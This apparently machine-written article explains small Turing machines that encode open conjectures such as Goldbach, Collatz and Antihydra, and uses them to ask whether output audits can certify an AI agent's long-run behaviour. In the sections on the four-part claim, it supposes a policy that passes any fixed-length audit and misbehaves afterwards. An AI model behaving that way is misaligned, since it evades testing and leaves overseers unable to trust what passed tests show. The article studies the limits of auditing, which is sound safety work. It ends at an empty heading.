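# Small programs that encode open conjectures, and what they imply about auditing AI agents by their outputs

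## Background: programs, halting and the claim to be tested

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute. Some of the programs it studies are very small and search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, stopping only if they find one. One of them has 27 rows of rules and searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a statement about prime numbers that has been open since 1742. It fits into a few dozen bytes, and nobody knows whether it ever stops.

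People mostly assess AI agents by watching what they do in tests. If watching a program like this, only a few dozen bytes long, cannot settle what it will eventually do, perhaps watching a trained agent cannot settle what it will eventually do either, and a passed test is weaker evidence than it seems. That inference has several steps, and its terms need defining before each step is examined.

### Turing machines and halting

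A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a simple model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm an ordinary computer can. It has a tape, endless in both directions and divided into cells, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. In the machines discussed here, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. A finite table of rules governs the head. Each row of the table is a state, and the machine is always in exactly one state. At each step, the machine looks up the entry for its current state and the symbol under the head. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (one cell left or right) and the next state. An entry can also be "halt", which stops the machine.

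Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, a survey of the subject, uses this two-state machine as an example:

| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape, with a 0 in every cell. It is easy to run by hand. The last column below shows the only four cells the machine ever visits, with the cell under the head in bold.

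| Step | State | Head reads | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | | | 0 0 **0** 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | write 1, right, to B | 0 0 1 **0** |
| 2 | B | 0 | write 1, left, to A | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | write 1, left, to B | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | write 1, left, to A | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | write 1, right, to B | 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halt | 1 **1** 1 1 |

To halt is to stop running, and this machine halts at its sixth step. Other machines never halt. One example has a single state and two rules: on a 0, write 1, move right and stay in the same state; on a 1, halt. On a blank tape the head always moves on to another 0, so the machine writes 1s forever. Its rules are simple enough that we can see this by reading them. That isn't true of every machine, and Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine whether each machine halts.

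The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. This maximum exists because there are only finitely many such machines. No two-state machine that halts runs longer than the one above, so BB(2) = 6. A two-state machine started on a blank tape and still running after six steps will therefore run forever. If BB(n) is known, the same test works for machines with n states.

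A program's size can be measured by its number of states or, more finely, by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. The table of a Turing machine with n states has 2n entries. Each entry is either "halt" or one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of n next states, which makes 4n + 1 possibilities. There are thus (4n + 1)²ⁿ tables, or 6,561 with two states. With 27 states there are 109⁵⁴, and specifying one takes 366 bits, about 46 bytes. Renaming the states does not change what a machine does, so slightly fewer bits are enough. After allowing for that, Aaronson puts the requirement at n log₂ n bits plus a term that grows no faster than n.

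Description length depends on the language, so a program that is short as a table of rules may not be as short in Python. It also puts no simple limit on how long the program runs or how much tape it uses, which is why even a 46-byte program can be hard to predict.

### Goldbach's conjecture as a search

In 1742 Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler with an observation about sums of primes, which are whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The modern form of Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5.

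Checking whether an even number is the sum of two primes takes finitely many steps. For 28, the check subtracts each prime in turn, starting with the smallest, and tests whether the result is prime. Subtracting 2 leaves 26 and subtracting 3 leaves 25, neither of which is prime. Subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is prime, so 28 passes. If every prime up to 14 had failed, no two primes would sum to 28, and 28 would refute the conjecture. A counterexample search checks 4, 6, 8 and every later even number in turn, and halts at the first one that fails. Because each check is finite, the search eventually reaches a counterexample if one exists, so it halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true.

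*The Collatz Problem, the Halting Problem and Randomness* (Calude, 2019) calls a conjecture of this sort finitely refutable, meaning that if it is false, checking a finite number of cases is enough to disprove it. Logicians use the term Π₁ sentence for the same idea, which Aaronson describes as a statement that some computer program runs forever. A 27-state Turing machine carries out the Goldbach search, and *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture* (Leng, 2024) reports verifying the machine with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

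Running the search can disprove the conjecture but cannot prove it. If the conjecture is false, the search reaches a counterexample after a finite time, and anyone can repeat the disproof. If it is true, the search runs forever, because there is always another even number to check. By 2013, Tomás Oliveira e Silva's distributed computer search had confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but infinitely many cases remain.

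Mathematicians have better tools than checking cases, and recently AI does too. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, again with a check in Lean. In the weaker version, the two numbers that add up to each even number need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime qualifies because it has one prime factor, and 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 qualifies because it has three. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved this only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The new proof needs neither restriction, but it doesn't prove the original conjecture, which requires both numbers to be prime. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis,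 2026), posted on 4 December 2026, still treats Goldbach's conjecture as neither proved nor refuted.

### Why the Collatz conjecture is different

Many conjectures about whole numbers do not fit a counterexample search this neatly. The best-known example is the Collatz conjecture, which is based on a simple rule: if a number is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 7, repeating the rule gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

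A counterexample could take two forms. A number's sequence might enter a loop that doesn't include 1, which a computer can detect in finite time because a value repeats. Or the sequence might continue forever without reaching 1 or repeating a value. However many steps someone followed, this second kind of sequence would look no different from one that reaches 1 a little later.

A program that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, moving to the next number once the current one has reached 1, would get stuck on the first runaway number. It would run forever if the conjecture were true, and also if a runaway number made it false. Testing many numbers in parallel lets the program continue past a runaway number but does not help it recognise one. Somebody might one day prove that a particular number runs away, but the proof would have to come from an argument about the rule, because computing more steps from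 that number cannot prove it.

The loop half of the problem does suit a counterexample search. bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies busy beavers, has published a 124-state machine designed to halt only if some unknown loop exists, with a note that nobody had yet proved the machine correct. For the full conjecture, Calude cites a proof that some program halts exactly when the conjecture is false. The proof does not produce the program, and Calude leaves finding it as an open question.

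It is easy to prove that some program halts exactly when the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, any program that runs forever will do, and if it is false, any program that halts will do. This proves that a suitable program exists, although nobody knows which of the two kinds it is. Aaronson makes the same point to explain why researchers in this field always state their results for an "explicit" machine. The Goldbach machine is interesting because people can write it down without first knowing whether the conjecture is true.

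The Collatz conjecture is also open. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, lists it as open and reports a partial result from September 2026 that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. A result about a fraction of all numbers cannot rule out a single starting number that never reaches 1.

### Policies and output audits

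A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines this formally. The history of an interaction is a finite list of observations and actions, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ, aₜ). For a chatbot, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are the replies. Given a history, a policy assigns a probability to every possible next action. The policy may also use side information available when the agent acts, such as a clue that it is being tested.

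An output audit is a finite test of what a policy does, carried out without examining its code or its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). The definition follows what Santos-Grueiro calls a behavioral alignment test, and it covers most current practice, from benchmarks to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Even a long, clever audit that records every word covers only a finite set of histories. If two policies produce the same results with the same probabilities on all of those histories, the audit cannot distinguish them, even if they behave differently elsewhere. An audit can still catch real failures and show how a policy behaves within the range tested, but a pass does not establish how the policy behaves outside that range.

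A Turing machine started on a blank tape is a limited agent because it observes nothing from outside. At each step, an observer who cannot see its transition table or tape learns only whether the machine is still running. This is enough to compare watching the machine with auditing an agent's outputs, but getting from a machine that halts to an agent that misbehaves requires a further construction.

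### The claim in four parts

The claim under examination is that even a short learned policy may behave in ways that no finite audit of its outputs can expose. It needs all of the following:

- (a) Some very short programs have a long-run behaviour that nobody can determine.
- (b) No audit length is enough for all programs of a given kind.
- (c) Learned policies can be programs of this kind.
- (d) Nothing except outputs is available to the auditor.

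In part (a), "can" may mean that nobody has managed it so far, or that no proof from accepted axioms could ever do it. The Goldbach machine is an example only of the first meaning. If someone proved the conjecture next year, we would know that the machine runs forever.

Part (b) is the claim that, for any audit length fixed in advance, some program of the kind in question behaves well for that long and misbehaves afterwards. The length has to be fixed first because no single program can misbehave and still escape every audit. If a program misbehaves at step 1,000, an audit of 1,000 steps catches it.

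Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes a similar argument about inputs instead of steps. Agarwal argues that a finite set of test inputs can never certify that a system is aligned (behaves as people intend) over an unlimited range of inputs, because another system could give the same answers on every tested input and differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's toy example, a system answers 1 to any number between 0 and 1 that is above a hidden threshold, and 0 to the others. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but both give the same answers to a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A tester who knows the rule could tell them apart by trying 0.05. Agarwal's general bound avoids this problem by fixing the queries first and choosing the boundary afterwards. Großmann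 (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats Agarwal's conclusion and adds that such results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

Part (c) raises two questions, one about what a trained network could compute and one about what training is likely to produce. Agarwal already addresses the first by limiting the part of the argument that rests on undecidability to architectures that can imitate any Turing machine. This excludes deployed language models, which have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision. For these models, Agarwal relies instead on the result that checking a property of a network exactly is possible in principle but can take an impractically long time.

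Part (d) concerns what the auditor has access to. A customer using a chat window sees little besides the replies, whereas a company testing its own model also has the weights. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit for auditors who can observe only behaviour, and concludes that overcoming it would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

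## How the Goldbach machine works

An anonymous author posted the 27-state machine's rule table on the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 May 2016 and commented on Aaronson's blog under the name "code golf addict". Code golf is the pastime of writing a program in as few characters as possible. Here the aim was to use as few states as possible, regardless of speed.

### Splitting an even number in two

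The machine stores a number as a row of 1s with a 0 at either end, so 4 is 1111. To test an even number n, it uses a row of n + 1 cells, all 1s except for a single 0. That 0 divides the 1s into two numbers that add up to n. For n = 4, the row 11101 stands for 3 + 1. Moving the 0 one cell to the left gives 11011, which stands for 2 + 2.

The divider starts in the second-last cell. The machine tests the right-hand number for primality and, if it is prime, tests the left-hand number too. If either test fails, the machine moves the divider one cell to the left and tries again. If both numbers are prime, n has passed. The machine then overwrites the divider with a 1 and adds another 1 at the left end, which leaves a row of 1s whose length is n + 2, the next even number. If no left-hand number remains, every split has failed and the machine halts.

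When the machine reaches a new n, it first tests the whole undivided row for primality. The test always fails, because n is even and greater than 2. The rules for a left-hand number that fails the test then add a cell at the right end and put the divider in place. This lets the machine set up each new row with rules it already has, though the test contributes nothing to the search.

### Testing for primes with two markers

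The machine tests whether m is prime by trial division, checking whether each d from 2 to m − 2 divides m. A table of 27 states cannot hold an arbitrarily large number, so the machine keeps track of d by position on the tape. A 0 in cell d + 1 of the number closes off the first d cells as a circular track. One marker, also a 0, starts in cell 1 and goes round the track, returning to cell 1 after cell d. A second marker starts in cell d + 2 and moves right. The two advance together, one cell at a time. When the second marker passes the end of the number, the machine checks whether the first is in cell d. If it is, d divides m.

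For m = 6 and d = 2, the markers move like this:

| Marker on the track (cells 1 and 2) | Marker heading right |
|---|---|
| cell 1 | cell 4 |
| cell 2 | cell 5 |
| cell 1 | cell 6 |
| cell 2 | past the end |

The first marker finishes in cell 2, so 2 divides 6. For m = 5, the second marker has one fewer cell to cross and the first finishes in cell 1, so 2 does not divide 5. When the machine then tries 3, the second marker starts in cell 5 and passes the end after one move. This leaves the first marker in cell 2 of a three-cell track, so 3 does not divide 5 either. For d = 4, the second marker would have to start in cell 6, outside the number. No divisors are left to try, so 5 is prime.

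The method works because the first marker's final position shows whether d divides m. When the second marker is in cell d + 1 + k, the first is in the cell reached by counting k cells round the d-cell track. The second marker passes the end when it reaches cell m + 1, where k = m − d. The first marker is then in cell d exactly when d divides m − d, and therefore m.

The machine needs no markers to test 1, 2 or 3. It rejects 1 at once, and it accepts 2 and 3 because there are no whole numbers from 2 to m − 2 to try.

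### The first two even numbers

The table below follows the machine through n = 4 and n = 6.

| n | Row | Split | Right-hand number | Left-hand number | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1111 | none | | 4: 2 divides it | insert the divider |
| 4 | 11101 | 3 + 1 | 1: not prime | not tested | move the divider left |
| 4 | 11011 | 2 + 2 | 2: prime | 2: prime | go on to 6 |
| 6 | 111111 | none | | 6: 2 divides it | insert the divider |
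| 6 | 1111101 | 5 + 1 | 1: not prime | not tested | move the divider left |
| 6 | 1111011 | 4 + 2 | 2: prime | 4: 2 divides it | move the divider left |
| 6 | 1110111 | 3 + 3 | 3: prime | 3: prime | go on to 8 |

When the machine tests 4, the markers start in cells 1 and 4. After one move, the first marker is in cell 2 and the second is past the end, so 2 divides 4.

The machine starts on a blank tape and applies one rule per step. It completes the row for 4 at step 15, the row for 6 at step 76 and the row for 8 at step 210. During the first 15 steps, before it starts on 4, it writes 11, determines that 2 is prime and moves on because there is no number to the left.

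### The rule table

The machine's states are numbered 0 to 26, and it starts in state 0. In the table below, "1 R 23" means "write 1, move right, go to state 23".

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 R 23 | 1 R 1 | begin testing a number, or lengthen the row for the next n |
| 1 | 0 L 17 | 1 R 2 | reject 1 |
| 2 | 0 L 21 | 1 R 3 | accept 2 |
| 3 | 0 L 21 | 0 L 4 | place the second marker, or accept the number if no divisors remain |
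| 4 | 1 R 9 | 1 L 5 | set up the first marker |
| 5 | 0 R 4 | 0 L 5 | walk to the start of the number |
| 6 | 0 L 8 | 0 L 7 | check whether the first marker has to go back to cell 1 |
| 7 | 1 R 9 | 0 L 7 | find the first marker |
| 8 | 0 R 9 | 0 L 8 | take the first marker back to cell 1 |
| 9 | 0 R 10 | 0 R 26 | write the first marker |
| 10 | 1 R 10 | 0 R 11 | close the track at cell d + 1 |
| 11 | 1 R 12 | 1 R 11 | pick up the second marker |
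| 12 | 0 L 14 | 0 L 13 | put it down one cell further on, or notice the end |
| 13 | 1 L 6 | 1 L 13 | walk back to the track |
| 14 | 0 L 15 | 1 L 14 | walk back to the track for the final check |
| 15 | 1 R 16 | 1 L 19 | check whether d divides the number |
| 16 | 1 L 17 | never happens | clear the track after finding a divisor |
| 17 | 1 L 18 | 1 L 17 | erase the 0 in front of a failed number |
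| 18 | 0 R 9 | 0 L 25 | write the divider one cell further left |
| 19 | 1 R 20 | 1 L 19 | erase the first marker |
| 20 | 1 R 2 | 1 R 20 | clear the track and go on to the next d |
| 21 | 0 L 22 | 1 L 21 | walk to the 0 in front of a prime |
| 22 | 0 R 0 | 1 L 24 | look for a number to the left |
| 23 | 1 L 24 | 1 R 23 | erase the divider after n passes |
| 24 | 0 R 0 | 1 L 24 | walk to the start of the next number to test |
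| 25 | **halt** | 1 R 24 | check that a left-hand number remains |
| 26 | 1 L 18 | 1 R 26 | walk right to the divider and erase it |

The machine halts only in state 25, on reading a 0. When the right-hand number fails its test, the head moves left to the divider in state 17 and erases it. In state 18 it replaces the last 1 of the left-hand number with a 0, which becomes the new divider, and moves one cell further left, entering state 25. If it reads a 1 there, some of the left-hand number remains and the machine goes back to test the new split; otherwise the left-hand number has run out and the machine halts. When the left-hand number fails its test, the head first finds the divider using states 9 and 26, then continues from state 18 in the same way.

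An observer would thus be waiting for the machine to use one entry out of 54.

### From 7,902 states to 21

The first Goldbach machines were far larger. Yedidia's master's thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), which Aaronson supervised at MIT, gave one with 7,902 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in a paper with the same title, reduced the count to 4,888. They wrote the search in Laconic, a higher-level language resembling Java or Python, and compiled it into a Turing machine. The machine first writes a program onto its tape and then interprets it. According to Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the interpreter alone takes about 4,000 states, so most of the 4,888 states have nothing to do with prime numbers.

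In the comments under that announcement, Aaronson called it an open question whether a 50-state Goldbach machine could exist. A commenter called code golf addict guessed that a few hundred states should be enough. Within the month, people settled the question by writing the states by hand, without an interpreter. Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* that a reader, Jared Showalter, had built a machine with 73 states and cut it to 43, while code golf addict had cut another from 31 to 27.

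Showalter's *Goldbach Turing machine with 47 states* presents an intermediate version, with a full commentary, that uses a different algorithm. It gives each number two cells, one to record whether the number is prime and one for markers. For each n, it runs the sieve of Eratosthenes, crossing out the multiples of 2, then of 3 and so on. It then moves two markers inward from the ends of the list, looking for a pair of primes. A sieve does less unnecessary work than trial division, but its bookkeeping takes more states.

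The 27-state machine was published after 2015, the year some accounts give. Its GitHub page has a later date, and Aaronson would hardly have left the 50-state question open in 2016 if a 27-state machine had been public for a year.

States 22 and 24 in the table above have identical entries, so removing one leaves 26 states. The 25-state table in bbchallenge's *Cryptids*, a list of machines tied to open problems, shows how to remove another. The machine uses only one of state 16's rules, the one for reading a 0. State 4's rule for reading a 0 is the same as state 7's, so if state 5 leads to state 7 instead of state 4, state 4 no longer needs that rule. State 16's rule can then take its place, and state 16 can be removed.

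In October 2026 Google DeepMind cut the number of states to 21. bbchallenge lists the new table directly below the 25-state one. Working through it by hand confirms that it is a Goldbach search. The machine stores each number with one extra 1, so 0 is a single 1 and 4 is 11111. It splits 4 into 4 + 0, 3 + 1 and then 2 + 2, where it finds two primes and goes on to 6 + 0. It tests the left-hand number first and halts when that number reaches 0.

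### Checking that the machine does what its author intended

A table of 27 states is easy to get wrong and hard to proofread. The outline that code golf addict posted beside the table swaps the two results of the division test, so that finding a divisor counts as proof that a number is prime. The table has them right, but a reader who relied on the outline would misunderstand the machine.

For eight years the checks were informal. Yedidia "verified" Showalter's 43-state machine in May 2016. When Leng brought this up in 2024, Alex Meiburg, another contributor to the discussion, found Aaronson's explanation of what the word had meant. Yedidia had talked to Showalter, worked out which parts of the machine's behaviour were supposed to generate primes and search for counterexamples, and watched it do so in a simulator. Showalter had also provided a way to test halting with a fake counterexample.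 Changing one line of the accompanying C program makes it treat 7 as composite. The search then stops at 12, because the only way to write 12 as a sum of two primes is 5 + 7.

That trick shows that the halt works at 12, but a simulation covers only finitely many numbers, so a proof is needed to show that the machine handles every larger number correctly. The proof must show that, from the row for any even n greater than 2, the machine reaches the row for n + 2 if n is the sum of two primes and halts if it is not. Leng announced a Lean proof for the 27-state machine on 9 November 2024, the reduction to 26 states on 16 November and the reduction to 25 a day later. Leng's repository *goldbach_tm*, under the username lengyijun, contains proofs for the 25-state machine and for code golf addict's earlier 31-state one. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) cites the 25-state construction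 and its verification.

Leng's proof settles what the machine does with each even number, so the difficulty of predicting whether it halts cannot come from obscure code.

### Description length

The 366 bits given earlier for 27 states treat "halt" as a single table entry with no symbol or direction. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of busy beaver machines, uses a convention in which a halting entry can also write a symbol and move. This gives (4(n + 1))²ⁿ possible tables for n states, so specifying one takes 2n log₂(4(n + 1)) bits. For 27 states, this is 54 × log₂ 112, or about 368 bits.

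| Date | Author | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Yedidia | 7,902 | 236,000 |
| May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | 4,888 | 139,000 |
| May 2016 | Showalter | 73 | 1,199 |
| May 2016 | Showalter | 47 | 713 |
| May 2016 | Showalter | 43 | 642 |
| May 2016 | code golf addict | 31 | 434 |
| May 2016 | code golf addict | 27 | 368 |
| November 2024 | Leng | 26 | 351 |
| November 2024 | Leng | 25 | 335 |
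| October 2026 | Google DeepMind | 21 | 271 |

The 25-state machine thus fits into 42 bytes and the 21-state machine into 34. Both figures can be lower, because renaming a machine's states doesn't change what it does. In the 25-state machine, there are 24! ways to name the states other than the starting one, which accounts for 79 bits. Without those bits, the machine needs about 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

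Description length depends on the language, so Yedidia and Aaronson chose Turing machines partly to avoid suspicion that their language made the programs look short. A language could have "test Goldbach's conjecture" as a built-in command, which would make the program one word long, but a one-tape machine with two symbols has no such commands. The machines start on a blank tape for the same reason. A universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other machine, needs only a handful of states, but somebody has to write the imitated program on its tape first, which moves the complexity from the states to the tape.

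The number of states is the size of the smallest machine anyone has found that searches for a counterexample, and it is a poor measure of how hard the conjecture is. Aaronson points out that if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, a one-state machine that loops forever would be equivalent to it.

### How long a run takes

Keeping the machine small makes it take more steps. It can move each marker by only one cell at a time, and for every move the head has to travel from one marker to the other and back.

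For a prime p and a trial divisor d, the first marker is on average near cell d/2 and the second near cell (p + d)/2, so they are about p/2 cells apart and a round trip takes about p steps. The second marker makes about p − d moves, so testing one divisor takes about p(p − d) steps. Testing every d from 2 to p − 2 therefore takes roughly p³/2 steps. A composite number usually takes far fewer, because the machine stops at the first divisor it finds.

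For a typical n, the search succeeds while the right-hand number is still a small prime and the left-hand number is a prime not far below n. Testing that large prime takes most of the steps, so checking n takes about n³/2 steps. Checking every even number up to N takes about N⁴/16 steps, so doubling N multiplies the work by 16.

A simulator running the machine at a billion steps a second would reach about N = 27,000 after a year. An ordinary program with a list of primes covers that range in a fraction of a second. The machine would need about 10⁷³ steps to reach 4 × 10¹⁸, the limit up to which a search has already confirmed the conjecture.

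Yedidia and Aaronson ran their larger, compiled machines for about a day, and none halted. Aaronson warned readers not to take this as evidence for the conjectures, because a machine compiled in the same way to check whether every perfect square is less than 5 took more than an hour to reach 9 and halt.

The earlier search rules out the 27-state machine halting within any number of steps that a real computer could carry out. Watching it run for a day, or for a thousand years, would therefore add nothing to what mathematicians already know about Goldbach's conjecture.

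## How small a machine can be and still pose an open question

Code golf addict designed the Goldbach machine around an open conjecture, whereas a learned policy comes from training, which searches through many possible settings of the weights and keeps those that score well. A learned policy is therefore more like the machines that people have found by going through every program of a given size. In its list of machines tied to open problems, bbchallenge calls the designed ones "constructed" and the found ones "discovered in the wild". The smallest discovered two-symbol machines have six states, while the smallest built for a conjecture that mathematicians had already posed have 14.

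### A machine built for powers of 2

In 1979 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for every n greater than 8, the number 2ⁿ written in base 3 contains the digit 2. In base 3 the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the places stand for 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 64 is 2101. The only known powers of 2 without a digit 2 are 1, 4 (11 in base 3) and 256 (100111). Vassil Dimitrov and Everett Howe proved that any other such power would have at least 26 digits equal to 1.

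Stérin and Woods (2021), in *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)*, built a machine that searches for one. Their first version has five states and four symbols, which are the three digits and a blank. It doubles a number over and over and checks each result for a 2. Doubling goes digit by digit from the right, and the amount to carry is always 0 or 1, so two states are enough:

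| Digit | If nothing is carried in | If 1 is carried in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 0 | write 1 |
| 1 | write 2 | write 0, carry 1 |
| 2 | write 1, carry 1 | write 2, carry 1 |

To double 2101, the machine turns the last 1 into 2, leaves the 0 as 0, turns the next 1 into 2, and turns the leading 2 into 1 and carries 1. The carried 1 becomes the new leading digit, which gives 11202, or 128.

The other three states check the result. One walks back over the digits looking for a 2, another returns the head to the start, and the last handles numbers that have no 2. This last state keeps a counter next to the number so that the machine can continue past 1, 4 and 256. The machine halts at the next number without a 2.

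To use only two symbols, Stérin and Woods wrote each of the four symbols as a pair of cells. The machine reads one cell at a time, so it needs extra states to store the first half of each pair, which brings the total to 15 states. They proved both versions correct. In October 2026, Stérin announced a version with 14 states. That same month, Charlie Reams published a 14-state machine, with a Lean formalization, that halts if and only if the Collatz rule has an unknown loop. The earlier machine for that problem had 124 states.

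The number of states is a fair way to compare the sizes of machines only if they have the same number of symbols. For a machine with n states and m symbols instead of two, Google DeepMind's formula for description length becomes mn log₂(2m(n + 1)) bits. The 15-state, two-symbol machine takes 180 bits to describe, while the five-state, four-symbol machine it simulates takes 112.

These figures show how small people have managed to make a machine for a particular conjecture. An even smaller machine that nobody designed might pose a hard question of its own, and finding out means going through all the small machines.

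### Every machine with up to five states

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this number is BB(5) required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or runs forever. Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. The bbchallenge collaboration proved it in 2024 using Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

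There are 21¹⁰ tables with five states, or 16,679,880,978,201. To avoid going through them one at a time, the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* starts with a nearly empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing entry, and then splits into cases, one for each way of filling that entry. Entries that a machine never uses stay empty, so a single case covers all the tables that differ only there. Naming the states in the order the machine reaches them removes copies that differ only in their state names, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

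The halting machines are easy to settle, because a computer can simulate 47 million steps quickly. For the others, the collaboration wrote programs called deciders, each of which can prove that machines of some family never halt. Most deciders look for a set of configurations (a configuration is the tape's contents, the state and the head's position). The set must include the starting configuration and no halting one, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to one that is also in the set. A machine with such a set can never halt. For the one-state machine that writes 1s forever, a suitable set contains every configuration in which the head is on a blank cell, with a row of 1s (or nothing) to its left and only blanks to its right.

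All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. The July 2026 issue of *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly digest of busy beaver research, reports that Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean, except for the proofs for these two machines. Those were also complete in Lean by 25 July.

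For every machine with five states or fewer, we know whether it halts when it starts on a blank tape. But a policy receives many different inputs, and when the input can vary, open questions begin below six states. The champions with two, three and four states halt on every input. *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021) still listed it as unknown whether the five-state champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape, does too. *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) attributes the difficulty to the Collatz-like rules that some of these small machines follow.

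### Antihydra

At six states, they appear on the blank tape as well. On 28 June 2024 a bbchallenge contributor called mxdys reported a six-state machine that seemed to behave randomly. Soon afterwards another contributor, Racheline, found the exact rule behind it. Contributors named the machine Antihydra because it resembles Hydra, a machine with two states and five symbols. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives its whole table:

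| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 R B | 1 R A |
| B | 0 L C | 1 L E |
| C | 1 L D | 1 L C |
| D | 1 L A | 0 L B |
| E | 1 L F | 1 R E |
| F | **halt** | 0 R A |

Every so often, the tape contains a row of a 1s, a single 0 and a row of b 1s, with the head just to the right of them in state E. Call this configuration A(a, b). The machine reaches A(0, 4) after 11 steps, and from then on it follows three rules:

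- A(a, 2b) goes to A(a + 2, 3b + 2).
- A(a + 1, 2b + 1) goes to A(a, 3b + 3).
- A(0, 2b + 1) halts.

If the length of the right-hand row is even, the left-hand row gains two 1s. If the length is odd, the left-hand row loses one 1, or the machine halts if that row is empty. Unless the machine halts, the right-hand row grows by about half.

| Steps so far | Left-hand row | Right-hand row | Change to the left-hand row |
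|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| 58 | 2 | 8 | +2 |
| 169 | 4 | 14 | +2 |
| 419 | 6 | 23 | −1 |
| 919 | 5 | 36 | +2 |
| 2,128 | 7 | 56 | +2 |
| 4,841 | 9 | 86 | +2 |
| 10,933 | 11 | 131 | −1 |
| 24,393 | 10 | 198 | +2 |

The left-hand row has no influence on the right-hand one. Each length n in the sequence 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, … leads to 3n/2 + 2, rounded down. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The same question fits into four lines of Python:

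```python
a, b = 0, 4
while a >= 0:
    a += 2 if b % 2 == 0 else -1
    b = 3 * b // 2 + 2
```

Nobody knows whether this loop ever ends.

There is a good reason to expect that it doesn't. Suppose that odd and even lengths come up like heads and tails of a fair coin. The height a of the left-hand row then follows a random walk, going up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let p be the chance that the walk ever gets one level below where it is now. Half the time it does so on the next move. The other half, it goes up by 2 and must then come down three levels, one after another, each with chance p. Therefore

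p = 1/2 + p³/2.

This is the same as p³ − 2p + 1 = 0, which factors into (p − 1)(p² + p − 1) = 0. The positive solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The walk gains half a level per move on average, so it has some chance of never coming back down, which rules out p = 1. To halt from height a, it must fall a + 1 levels, which has probability of about 0.618^(a+1).

At the start, when a = 0, that makes halting more likely than not. By the last line of the table, a is 10 and the chance has fallen to 0.5%. People have followed Antihydra through 2³⁸ applications of the rules. By then a had passed 2³⁷, as expected from an average gain of one half per application. With a that large, the estimated chance of halting is below 1 in 10 to the power of 28.7 billion.

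But each length determines the next, and nobody has proved that their parities behave like random ones. BusyBeaverWiki links the problem to an old one about powers of 3/2. Adding 3 to each length in the sequence gives K(3/2)ⁿ rounded down, for some constant K, so the parities depend on where these multiples of powers of 3/2 fall between whole numbers. Very little is known about that. Kurt Mahler asked whether any positive number ξ keeps the fractional part of ξ(3/2)ⁿ below 1/2 for every n, and the question is still open. Even a proof that odd and even lengths balance out in the long run would not settle whether Antihydra halts. The proof would also have to show how soon they balance, because a large enough excess of odd lengths at any point makes the machine halt.

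### Other cryptids

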